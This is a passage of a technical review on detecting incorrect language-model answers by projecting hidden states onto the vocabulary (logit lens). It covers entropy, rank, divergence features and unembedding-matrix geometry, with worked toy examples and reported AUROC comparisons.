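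Sorting the probabilities puts the largest first, whichever token it belongs to. This makes different questions comparable, but it removes the information about which token the model emitted. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore add the emitted token's probability and rank as separate inputs.

Where a task has fixed answers, researchers can choose the tokens in advance. Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, ask a model whether a statement is true or false and follow six words: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". Each word has several tokens, with and without capitals or a leading space. They average the logits over each such group G:

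z_ℓ(G) = (1/|G|) Σ z_ℓ(t), summed over the tokens t in G

Six numbers at each of 32 layers make 192 features, while a single hidden state of the same model has 4,096 coordinates. The features are logits, so adding a constant to every token's logit would change all six features at a layer without changing any probability. The method doesn't extend easily to open questions, where each question has its own answer token.

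When the possible answers are fixed, confidence can be normalized over the full vocabulary or over the answer tokens alone. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) measures it both ways, with the letters A and B as the answer tokens. In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary is often an ordinary word. Suppose A has a probability of 0.002 there and B has 0.001. The two-letter measure gives A a confidence of 0.67, although both letters have almost no probability in the full distribution.

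### Following the emitted token

Another family of features tracks the token that the model actually produced. Write p_ℓ for the projected distribution at layer ℓ and y for the emitted token. The simplest feature is the probability p_ℓ(y), and Jiang and colleagues use its curve over all the layers as the input to their classifier. *LLM Microscope* uses three related features:

rank_ℓ(y) = 1 + the number of tokens with a higher probability than y

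cross-entropy_ℓ(y) = −ln p_ℓ(y)

presence_ℓ(y) = 1 if y is in the top-p set, otherwise 0

The top-p set is the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *LLM Microscope* uses p = 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Together with entropy, this makes seven numbers per layer, or 224 for a single position in a 32-layer model.

Rank and probability measure different things. A token with a probability of 0.1 could rank first in a widely spread distribution, or second behind a token with 0.9. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to argue that the emitted token's probability is ambiguous without the rest of the distribution. Even if y has a probability of 0.5, the other 0.5 could belong to a single token or be spread across fifty.

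Cross-entropy contains the same information as probability on a different scale. When a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, the probability changes by less than 0.001, but the cross-entropy falls by 6.9. A logistic regression on cross-entropy can therefore detect changes in early layers, where the emitted token usually has a tiny probability. Top-p presence is much coarser because it changes only when the token crosses one of four boundaries.

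Under greedy decoding, the model always emits its most probable token, so that token's rank at the last layer is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The last layer's rank is informative only if the program samples tokens at random or researchers supply the text, but the rank at earlier layers can vary in any case. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* summarizes the token's ranks across layers with one number, the settling depth, which is the layer where the token settles as a fraction of the model's depth.

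Jiang and colleagues also plot the probability of the correct token on prompts that the model gets wrong. That curve can help explain a failure, but a detector can't use it as input because computing it requires the correct answer.

### Entropy at each layer

The entropy of each layer's projected distribution, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is a feature that does not depend on which token the model emitted. The following invented example uses a model with three layers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The model correctly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but answers "Rome" instead of "London" when asked which city hosted the 1908 Olympics. Each distribution comes from the hidden state at the last prompt token.

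| Answer | Layer | Paris | London | Rome | Entropy | Rank of emitted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (right) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 2 |
| Paris (right) | 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Paris (right) | 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Rome (wrong) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Rome (wrong) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Rome (wrong) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1 |

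For the second row, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. The right answer has the entropy trajectory (1.03, 0.80, 0.39) and the rank trajectory (2, 1, 1). The wrong answer has the entropy trajectory (1.08, 0.94, 0.82) and the rank trajectory (3, 2, 1). At layer 2, "Rome" is in the top-0.9 set but not in the top-0.5 set, which contains only "London". If a slow fall in entropy and a late rise in rank often accompany errors, a classifier trained on many such pairs could learn this.

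The formulas don't guarantee that these features distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If we swap the probabilities of London and Rome at all three layers, the model answers "London", which is correct, but the entropies are still 1.08, 0.94 and 0.82 because each sum has the same three terms in a different order. The emitted token's ranks are still 3, 2 and 1, and its cross-entropies and top-p presence don't change. A classifier with only these inputs must therefore give the correct "London" and the incorrect "Rome" the same score.

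*HALT* includes a variant that computes entropy over only the alternatives to the emitted token. This separates low confidence in the emitted token from disagreement among the alternatives. If the model assigns the emitted token a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 could be on one alternative or spread across many, and the variant mainly measures that difference.

### Comparing two distributions

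Entropy describes each layer on its own, so it can miss a change of mind. If one layer gives London 0.60 and Rome 0.35, and the next gives London 0.35 and Rome 0.60, the entropy stays at 0.82 while the leading answer changes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does register the change. It compares two distributions p and q with their average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

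The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when D uses natural logarithms. Swapping p and q doesn't change it. For the change from London to Rome, it is 0.03.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, made this quantity prominent, although they used it to choose better tokens and not to flag errors. At every step, their decoding method projects a set of early layers and picks the one that diverges most from the last layer N:

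M = the candidate layer ℓ with the largest JSD(p_N, p_ℓ)

It then scores each token t by ln p_N(t) − ln p_M(t), which favours tokens whose probability rose after layer M. In the paper's example about the capital of Washington state, the probability of "Seattle" stays similar through the layers, while that of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the higher ones. The subtraction could also give a high score to an absurd token whose probability rose from almost zero to slightly more, so the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.

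To motivate the rule, Chuang and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence from the last layer stayed high into the upper layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, it became very small from the middle layers on. They took the late changes as a possible sign that the model was adding factual knowledge. The divergence therefore depends partly on the kind of token, so a classifier given names from some answers and function words from others could learn that difference instead of correctness.

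A detection feature follows by computing the divergence at every layer instead of using it to pick one:

d_ℓ = JSD(p_ℓ, p_N)

In the three-token example, d₁ is larger for the right answer, "Paris" (0.21), than for "Rome" (0.11), because the final distribution for "Paris" is far more concentrated than the first. A large early divergence can therefore come from growing confidence as well as from a change of answer.

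The parametric knowledge score (PKS) applies the same divergence within one layer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, introduced it for models that answer from retrieved documents. They project the residual stream just before and just after the feed-forward block. In the notation used earlier, where m_ℓ is the state after attention and h_ℓ the state after the feed-forward block:

PKS_ℓ = JSD(lens(m_ℓ), lens(h_ℓ)), where lens(·) is the projected distribution

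Sun and colleagues then average the divergence over the response tokens to get one score per layer. The score's name reflects the view of feed-forward blocks as memories, but the score responds to any change a block makes to the projected distribution, including a rise in the probability of a comma. Since the divergence is symmetric, changing the leading token from "London" to "Rome" gives the same 0.03 as reversing that change. They describe their scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

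How to interpret a high PKS also depends on the task. When a reliable document is available, Sun and colleagues treat a high PKS as a warning that the model is relying on stored knowledge instead of the document. *LLM Microscope* uses the score on questions without documents and expects greater use of stored knowledge to accompany a more confident answer. A threshold chosen for one setting could therefore reverse the labels in the other.

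### Reading attention and feed-forward blocks separately

The features so far read the residual stream, which already combines the outputs of many blocks. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, also project the separate outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block at each layer. With a_ℓ for the first output and f_ℓ for the second, the full feature vector is

(H(a₁), H(f₁), H(h₁), …, H(a_L), H(f_L), H(h_L))

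where H(·) is the entropy of the projected distribution. This gives 3L numbers: 84 for the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, 96 for Llama 3 8B and 126 for the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B.

Yang and colleagues argue that attention carries information from the context while feed-forward blocks retrieve stored associations, and that the two may conflict when a model hallucinates. This conflict could be hard to detect in the residual stream if the two contributions partly cancel. A calculation that ignores normalisation and all earlier contributions shows why it can help to measure each block's entropy as well as the residual stream's. If the attention block adds 3 to London's logit and the feed-forward block adds 3 to Rome's, each output alone has an entropy of 0.37, but their sum has an entropy of 0.79 because London and Rome are tied. If both blocks add 3 to London instead, each output still has an entropy of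 0.37, but the entropy of their sum drops to 0.03.

The two block entropies are thus the same whether or not the blocks agree, and the conflict can be detected only by comparing them with the combined state. Yang and colleagues also test a direct measure of disagreement, JSD(lens(a_ℓ), lens(f_ℓ)), as an optional feature.

Projecting one block's output does not give the model's next-token prediction, because the model never unembeds that output on its own. Suppose the running total gives London a logit of 5 and the other two tokens 0, and a block then adds 2 to Rome's logit. Projected alone, the block's output gives Rome a probability of 0.79. After the addition, London has a probability of 0.95 and Rome 0.05. Yang and colleagues therefore call these distributions the "readout preferences" of an isolated contribution.

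The entropy feature measures how concentrated a block's distribution over tokens is, but not how much the block changes the residual stream. Yang and colleagues apply the final normalisation directly to each block's output, which in the models they use divides out the vector's size. A tiny output and one a hundred times larger in the same direction therefore have almost the same entropy, although the larger one changes the residual stream far more.

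Direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes alongside the logit lens, also projects a single layer's output, but treats the result as the amount that layer adds to each token's logit. These amounts can be summed across blocks if the normalisation is held fixed. Probabilities and entropies are not additive in this way, so summing the blocks' entropies does not give the entropy of the residual stream.

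### Storage and computation

Keeping every projection would take a great deal of memory. Yang and colleagues work out the figure for Llama 3 8B, with three readings per layer, 32 layers, about 128,000 tokens and four bytes per number:

3 × 32 × 128,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 49 MB per token

Storing the full distributions for 10,000 answers, with one position each, would take roughly 490 GB. The program instead computes the entropy of each distribution as soon as it is ready, then discards the distribution. This leaves 96 numbers per token, which take up 384 bytes at the same precision, or less than 4 MB for all 10,000 answers.

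This saves storage but not arithmetic, since the program still has to compute each full distribution before taking its entropy. One projection takes a multiplication for each of the 524 million entries of W_U, so 96 projections take about 50 billion. An ordinary pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion per token, so reading every location at a token takes about six times as many multiplications as processing that token normally. If the detector reads only one position in a 300-token text, it adds about 2 per cent to the work of the whole pass. Reading all 300 positions would multiply the work about sevenfold.

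Computing only Lee and Yoshinaga's chosen logits would take far fewer operations than projecting onto the whole vocabulary, because it needs only the rows of W_U for a few dozen tokens. But rank, entropy and normalised probability depend on the logits of every token in the vocabulary. The classifier itself uses negligible computation compared with the language model.

### Training and testing the classifier

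Labelling rules differ between studies. *LLM Microscope* counts an exact match as correct and otherwise uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge the answer. It counts unattempted questions as incorrect. Jiang and colleagues also count uncertain and irrelevant replies as incorrect. In a sample of about 200 errors that they sorted by hand, only a little over half named a wrong entity. A refusal may begin with a token that no factual answer would use, so part of a classifier's score could come from detecting refusals.

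Most of the classifiers are small. Jiang and colleagues use a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. *LLM Microscope* uses a random forest of 300 decision trees, which each split the examples by thresholds on the features and then vote. The trees don't need features on a common scale, which helps here because ranks can reach 128,000 while entropies stay below 12. Yang and colleagues try logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train a small transformer with about a million parameters, which processes the features token by token, so it can handle responses of different lengths.

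Researchers must keep the test questions out of training, and how they split the data determines how strict the test is. *LLM Microscope* trains on 80 per cent of 6,557 trivia questions and tests on the rest. A purely random split is risky when the data contain several versions of one question. Jiang and colleagues, for example, wrote more than 30,000 prompts, with multiple prompts for each fact. If one wording of a fact were in the training set and another in the test set, a classifier could score well by recognising the fact. Yang and colleagues use a "group-preserving" split, which keeps related examples in the same set.

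Lee and Yoshinaga use 6,084 statements from six domains, such as cities and scientific facts. Their test is harder because they train the classifier on five domains and test it on the sixth, so it can't rely on patterns peculiar to one subject. It can still rely on the form of the task, because every domain uses the same prompt and the same two permitted answers.

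## What information does the projection keep and lose?

In Llama 3 8B, the projection turns 4,096 numbers into 128,000, and most detectors then summarise those in a handful. Information about whether an answer is right could be lost in the normalisation, the multiplication by W_U, the softmax, the summary or the training of the classifier. Linear algebra shows that the multiplication loses very little and that most of the loss comes from the summary.

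### A linear classifier on all the logits

Write x = Norm(h) for the normalised hidden state and z = W_U x for its logits. A linear classifier on all the logits has one weight per token, collected in a vector w, and an offset c. Its score is

wᵀz + c = wᵀ(W_U x) + c = (W_Uᵀw)ᵀx + c

The last expression is a linear probe on the normalised hidden state, with weights b = W_Uᵀw, so a probe can match any linear classifier on the logits. In the toy matrix with Paris, London and Rome, for example, a classifier that subtracts Rome's logit from Paris's has weights w = (1, 0, −1), which gives b = (10, 0.03). For the state (0.3, 1), the classifier and the probe both give a score of 3.03.

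The reverse holds if W_U has full column rank, which means that every change in x changes at least one logit. The matrix W_UᵀW_U then has an inverse, and for any probe weights b the choice

w = W_U (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ b

satisfies W_Uᵀw = b. The two families therefore contain exactly the same classifiers. Nonlinear classifiers don't gain or lose any information either, because a program could recover x from the logits as (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹W_Uᵀz. The extra 123,904 numbers in Llama 3 8B only provide many ways of writing the same rule.

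This argument applies at every layer, even where the logit lens produces meaningless tokens because the layer's coordinates differ from the final layer's. A classifier that learns a separate weight for each logit doesn't depend on the tokens being meaningful. The difference in coordinates matters for detectors that use measures such as rank or entropy, which treat the projection as a real next-token prediction.

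### Do real unembedding matrices have full rank?

Training could in principle produce a W_U that ignores some directions completely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) provides a way to check this. It shows how to find a model's hidden dimension from its logits alone, by collecting logit vectors from many random prompts and counting how many independent directions they cover, allowing for rounding errors. The count can equal the hidden dimension only if both W_U and the collection of final hidden states have full rank.

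Carlini and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of six open models from their logits, and in five of them the estimate was within one of the true value. It was 1,599 out of 1,600 for GPT-2 XL, 2,047 out of 2,048 for Pythia 1.4B, and exactly right for Pythia 6.9B and two LLaMA models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 out of 768. When they ran this model in 64-bit arithmetic, it used all 768 dimensions, but about a dozen were so weak that rounding had hidden them. A matrix can therefore have full rank and still lose a few directions at ordinary numerical precision. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) also uses the fact that logits occupy a space with no more dimensions than the hidden state.

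A detector wouldn't need all 128,000 logits to keep this information. Carlini and colleagues point out that the logits of any subset of tokens larger than the hidden dimension normally have the same rank as the full set. Five thousand arbitrary tokens would probably be enough for Llama 3 8B. The six averaged logits that Lee and Yoshinaga use can capture at most six dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional normalised state.

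### What normalisation and softmax remove

Normalisation removes the length of the hidden state. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the normalised states as lying on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. LayerNorm also removes the average of the coordinates. Carlini and colleagues detected this from the models' outputs. After they subtracted the average logit vector, the number of independent directions fell by one for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. If wrong answers had longer hidden states than right ones, a probe on the raw states could use that difference, but a classifier on that layer's logits could not.

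Normalisation also lets a direction affect the logits when W_U gives it little or no weight. Without normalisation, changing the toy state from (0.3, 1) to (0.3, 3) barely moves the probability of Paris, from 0.952 to 0.954. With RMSNorm, the same change lowers it from 0.98 to 0.77, because the longer vector is divided by a larger number, which shrinks its first coordinate. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B that write mainly into directions with little weight in W_U. These neurons influence the output through the normalisation.

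Softmax subtracts the same number from every logit when we write its output as log probabilities:

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax hides a direction only if moving along it raises or lowers all logits equally. No direction in the toy example does this, because each column of W_U sums to zero, so the logits always sum to zero. For the hidden state (0.3, 1), the log probabilities are about −0.05, −6.05 and −3.08, and subtracting their average from each recovers the logits 3.01, −2.99 and −0.02.

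*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) analysed the unembedding matrices of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models after removing the uniform shift across all logits, which softmax cancels. Only the two Qwen models had hidden-state directions that the matrix mapped to nearly zero, and Xu traced these to coordinates where the normalisation's learned weight is close to zero. Softmax therefore seems to remove almost nothing that a classifier could use, if the classifier receives log probabilities rather than raw probabilities.

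### What the summaries discard

A detector can keep only the top 1,000 probabilities, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues do with the final output. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, this gives at most 1,000 equations for the 4,096 coordinates of x. Even if the detector also recorded which token each probability belonged to, at least 3,096 dimensions would remain free, limited only by the fact that every other token scored lower. Sorting the probabilities without recording their tokens loses more information, because the rows of W_U that produced them are then unknown.

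A complete ranking of the vocabulary would keep a lot of information about the hidden state, even without numerical scores. For 128,000 tokens, it settles about 8.2 billion pairwise comparisons, each of which shows on which side of a boundary the hidden state lies. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proves that complete rankings from enough prompts reveal the space of logits that W_U can produce, assuming that the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and that all logits vary equally. The usual rank feature keeps much less, because it doesn't record which tokens score above the emitted one.

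A classifier for Llama 3 8B that uses one entropy per layer receives 32 numbers instead of 131,072 hidden-state coordinates, and even *LLM Microscope* uses only 224 features. Many different sets of hidden states could therefore produce the same features. These counts don't show whether the lost information matters, because a single number would be enough if it tracked correctness well.

### Strongly and weakly read directions

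The multiplication by W_U keeps every direction when the matrix has full rank, but it makes some much fainter than others. The singular value decomposition (SVD) measures this by writing the matrix as a sum:

W_U = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden-state space, and the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors over the vocabulary. The singular values σᵢ run from largest to smallest. Moving x by one unit along vᵢ moves the logits by σᵢ along uᵢ. Full column rank means no singular value is zero.

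The two columns of the toy matrix are perpendicular, so its directions v₁ and v₂ are simply the two coordinates. Their singular values are the lengths of the columns:

σ₁ = √(10² + 10² + 0²) ≈ 14.1

σ₂ = √(0.01² + 0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.0245

Now suppose the second coordinate is 1 when the model's answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. The following table compares two such states, again without normalisation.

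| State | Logit of Paris | Logit of London | Logit of Rome | Probability of Paris | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1) | 3.01 | −2.99 | −0.02 | 0.952 | 0.203 |
| (0.3, −1) | 2.99 | −3.01 | 0.02 | 0.949 | 0.211 |

The states differ by 2 in the second coordinate, so a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the probability and entropy hardly change. Even the small difference in entropy is useless if the first coordinate varies at all, because the state (0.295, 1) also has an entropy of 0.211. Adding RMSNorm wouldn't help, since the two states in the table have the same length.

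### How a penalty hides a faint signal

A classifier that receives all three logits can still recover the second coordinate exactly. It needs the weights (16.7, 16.7, −33.3), which give a score of 1 for the first state and −1 for the second. However, researchers often train classifiers with an L2 penalty, which, like weight decay, increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. This helps prevent overfitting, but it also discourages large weights like these.

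The SVD shows how expensive they are. The smallest logit weights that read direction vᵢ with strength 1 are w = uᵢ/σᵢ, because W_Uᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ. Since uᵢ has length 1, the sum of the squared weights is 1/σᵢ². For a general probe with weights b, the smallest possible penalties are:

on the hidden-state weights: Σᵢ (vᵢ · b)²

on the logit weights: Σᵢ (vᵢ · b)² / σᵢ²

A probe on the normalised state has the same weight penalty for reading any direction, while a classifier on the logits has a penalty proportional to 1/σᵢ². In the toy case, reading the first coordinate from the logits requires the weights (0.05, −0.05, 0), which give a penalty of 0.005. Reading the second gives a penalty of 1,667, about 333,000 times as large.

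How much this matters depends on how strongly the state varies along each direction. Take ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the penalty, and suppose that the state's components along the directions vᵢ are uncorrelated. If the component along vᵢ has variance s², the penalty leaves a fraction

s²σᵢ² / (s²σᵢ² + λ)

of the weight that would otherwise be best. With s² = 1 and λ = 1, the toy classifier keeps 99.5 per cent of its weight on the first coordinate and 0.06 per cent on the second. The two kinds of classifier can therefore express the same rules but learn different ones from the same data.

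If both coordinates have a variance of 1, dividing each logit by its standard deviation reduces the ratio of the penalties from 333,000 to 2. But this works so well only because Rome's logit depends on the second coordinate alone. In a real model, each logit mixes thousands of directions, so rescaling the logits one by one wouldn't usually isolate a direction that has little effect on them. Dividing the logits' component in each pattern uᵢ by σᵢ would make the penalties equal, but it would also undo the projection.

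### How uneven are real models?

The toy matrix greatly exaggerates the problem. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) sorted the directions by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. The dark space is the bottom band, the 5 per cent that W_U scales down most, and has 205 dimensions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) write that its effect on the logits is negligible. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that singular values are rarely exactly zero in practice, but they found the bottom 5 per cent to be markedly smaller than the rest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

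Xu's measurements suggest that "negligible" is too strong. The average squared singular value in the bottom band was between 0.31 and 0.41 of the average over all directions. A typical step in this band moves the logits a little more than half as far as a typical step elsewhere. The L2 penalty for using this band is roughly 2.4 to 3.2 times the penalty for using a direction of average strength. The 5 per cent cutoff is a convention and does not mark a sudden drop. In every model, the largest singular value in the band was within 0.3 per cent of the next one above it.

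The hidden states also vary more in the bottom band than its size would suggest. In Xu's ten models, the band held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance in the last layers before the final one. By the ridge formula, a larger variance makes a direction easier to learn and can offset much of the extra penalty. A signal in the dark space would then not be much harder to learn from the full logits than the same kind of signal elsewhere.

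The Qwen models are a partial exception. Two directions in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B had singular values below 5 per cent of the bottom band's median, so a signal along them would almost disappear from the logits. Their penalty is at least 400 times that of a median direction in the band. At the last layer, these directions accounted for 43 and 38 per cent, respectively, of the squared length of the component that Xu removed from the band.

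The largest singular values can also be uneven. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) reports that about 10 to 30 singular values of GPT-2's token-embedding matrix stand out above the rest, which quickly level off. This 50,257-by-768 matrix is also the model's unembedding matrix, so a penalised classifier on GPT-2's logits would incur an especially small penalty for using these few directions.

A direction with a small singular value can still matter for the answer. The singular value measures how much moving in that direction changes the logits across the whole vocabulary, counting every token equally, whereas the model's choice depends on the few leading tokens. If the first toy coordinate is 0, changing the second from 1 to −1 moves Rome from last place to first, although its probability rises only from 0.327 to 0.340. Xu found that changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than random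 changes of the same length, but on average changed the predicted distribution several times as much. Features that track the leading tokens may therefore pick up some of the changes in this band.

### Why a lossy summary can still help

Every vocabulary-space feature is a function of the hidden states, so it can't contain information that they lack. It can still improve a classifier that is too simple to compute the feature itself. Suppose the toy model is right when it gives a high probability to either Paris or London, and wrong when it gives them equal probability. The states (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0) belong to right answers, and (0, 0) to a wrong one. A linear probe can't separate the right answers from the wrong one, because its score for (0, 0) is always the average of its scores for the other two states. A single threshold on entropy can, because the entropies are 0.21 for both right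 answers and 1.10 for the wrong one.

The projection's advantage grows when the classifier uses many layers. A rule such as "the entropy stays high until the last few layers" needs only 32 weights when the inputs are entropies. When the inputs are hidden states, the same rule is a complicated nonlinear function of 131,072 numbers. A neural network could learn it in principle, but probably not from a few thousand labelled answers. The projection is a useful starting point because training on a huge amount of text has already fitted W_U to word prediction.

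The large number of coordinates also causes problems for linear probes. With 131,072 weights and 5,000 training examples, a probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Kongmanee notes that probes often reach high accuracy too easily on simple tasks with high-dimensional hidden states. Entropy features contain less information, but they could do better on new questions because they are harder to overfit.

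### What a failed detector could mean

A classifier on vocabulary-space features could fail to tell right answers from wrong ones for several reasons. The table lists each possible reason with a comparison that would support it.

| Possible cause | Where the problem arises | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden states are alike for right and wrong answers | Before the projection | Flexible probes on the raw states also fail, even with plenty of data |
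| The signal is in the length or average of the hidden state | Normalisation | A probe works on the raw states but not on the normalised ones |
| The signal is in directions that W_U scales down | Training on the logits | A classifier on all the logits improves when the directions are rescaled by 1/σ |
| The lens misreads early layers | Projection with the wrong coordinates | The same features work with a tuned lens |
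| The features omit the signal | Computing ranks, entropies or top-k lists | A classifier on all the logits works, but one on the features fails |
| The classifier is too simple for the pattern | Choice of classifier | A nonlinear classifier works on the same features |
| The classifier has learned quirks of its training data | Training | It works on the training questions but fails on new ones |

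A detector can lose information for more than one reason. A study that compares only a linear probe on raw hidden states with a classifier on entropies changes the normalisation, the weighting of directions and the summary at once. If the probe does better, the hidden states contain a usable signal, but the comparison doesn't show which step removed it.

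## How well do vocabulary-space features detect wrong answers?

Classifiers that use vocabulary-space features usually do much better than chance, with AUROCs mostly between 0.7 and 0.95 on question-answering data. It is less clear how much the projection contributes, because few experiments compare the same layers and positions with and without it. Features from a model's ordinary output also sometimes detect wrong answers nearly as well as features from its middle layers.

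### Facts that a model recalls only sometimes

Jiang and colleagues studied errors on facts that the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 got right when the prompt was worded differently. To find these facts, they rewrote entries from CounterFact, a dataset of subject–relation–object triples, using several wordings for each relation. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" it generated a statement that this wasn't clear from the biographical information.

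They applied the logit lens at the last prompt token and tracked the first token of the correct answer under both wordings. Under the wording that failed, they also tracked the first token of the wrong answer. The table shows how often each token ranked first or in the top five before the output layer. The figures are averages over relations, using the layer with the highest frequency for each relation.

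| Token followed | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token, when the model answers correctly | 77.57% | 93.21% |
| Correct token, when the model answers wrongly | 31.28% | 56.71% |
| Wrong token that the model emits | 68.04% | 92.70% |

When the model was wrong, the correct token usually didn't rank first at any layer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors come from failed recall. In fewer cases, the correct token rose in rank in the middle layers, then fell as later layers suppressed it. The logit lens can miss information that a layer encodes in another form, so the low ranks don't prove that the model had retrieved nothing.

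A detector can't use the middle row, because that would require already having the correct token. It has to separate the first row from the last, whose top-five frequencies are almost the same. The timing differed more. Under the logit lens, correct tokens became prominent around layer 20 of 32, while wrong ones typically appeared only in the last two layers. Under the tuned lens, wrong tokens often had noticeable probability from the earliest layers, before the model could have processed much of the question.

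Some of these early readings, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as guesses, may only reflect how common the words are. In their hand-sorted sample of 204 errors, 38 were expressions of uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant text. These replies often begin with common words such as "not", and a tuned lens learns to give common words some probability at every layer.

They then trained a support vector machine on the emitted token's probability curves. The table gives its accuracy in per cent using each lens's curve alone and both curves together.

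| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 84.9 | 84.0 | 87.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.4 | 76.4 | 82.2 |

These results were a good reason to study the curves further, but they don't show how much the curves add. Jiang and colleagues didn't report what share of the answers in the classifier's data was wrong. If it were 80 per cent, a program that called every answer wrong would be right 80 per cent of the time. They also didn't test a hidden-state probe on the same prompts, and their random split could put some wordings of a fact in the training set and others in the test set.

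### Six models with a hidden-state baseline

*LLM Microscope* includes the missing baseline. It tests six instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on two datasets. TriviaQA contains open trivia questions, which the models answered without supporting documents. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, which the models had to answer with a single letter. For MMLU, the classifiers were trained on 14,042 questions and tested on another 1,531. The labels record whether the model's own answer was correct.

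The lens classifier used entropy, rank, cross-entropy and top-p presence from all layers. The hidden-state classifier used the vector from the single layer that worked best. Both were random forests. The third method was to ask the model, after it had answered, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Model | TriviaQA: lens | TriviaQA: hidden state | TriviaQA: asking | MMLU: lens | MMLU: hidden state | MMLU: asking |
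|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.783 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.512 | 0.771 | 0.684 | 0.501 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.592 | 0.843 | 0.736 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.939 | 0.728 | 0.562 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.629 |

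The lens features had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons with hidden states. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B on MMLU.

Asking the model was nearly useless for the two Llama 2 models but worked well for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, where the small difference from the lens features wasn't statistically significant. For Gemma on TriviaQA, asking for a confidence rating before the model answered gave 0.742, compared with 0.747 for the lens. In these two cases, a user without access to the model's internals could have done about as well as the lens classifier. On MMLU, asking did much worse than the lens for every model except Qwen 2.5 3B, where the gap was 0.08.

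The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens on the three Llama models for which it was available. Its AUROC was 0.001 to 0.008 lower on TriviaQA and 0.007 to 0.028 lower on MMLU. The biases that Belrose and colleagues found in the logit lens therefore don't seem to have limited this classifier much.

### Why the gap doesn't show that projection helps

The lens and hidden-state classifiers differed in more than whether the states were projected onto the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, the lens classifier used features from 32 layers, while the hidden-state classifier used one vector from one layer. If correctness depends on how a prediction develops through the network, a single layer can't show it, with or without projection. *LLM Microscope* also describes computing the lens features at each position in the sequence, while the hidden states came only from the first answer token.

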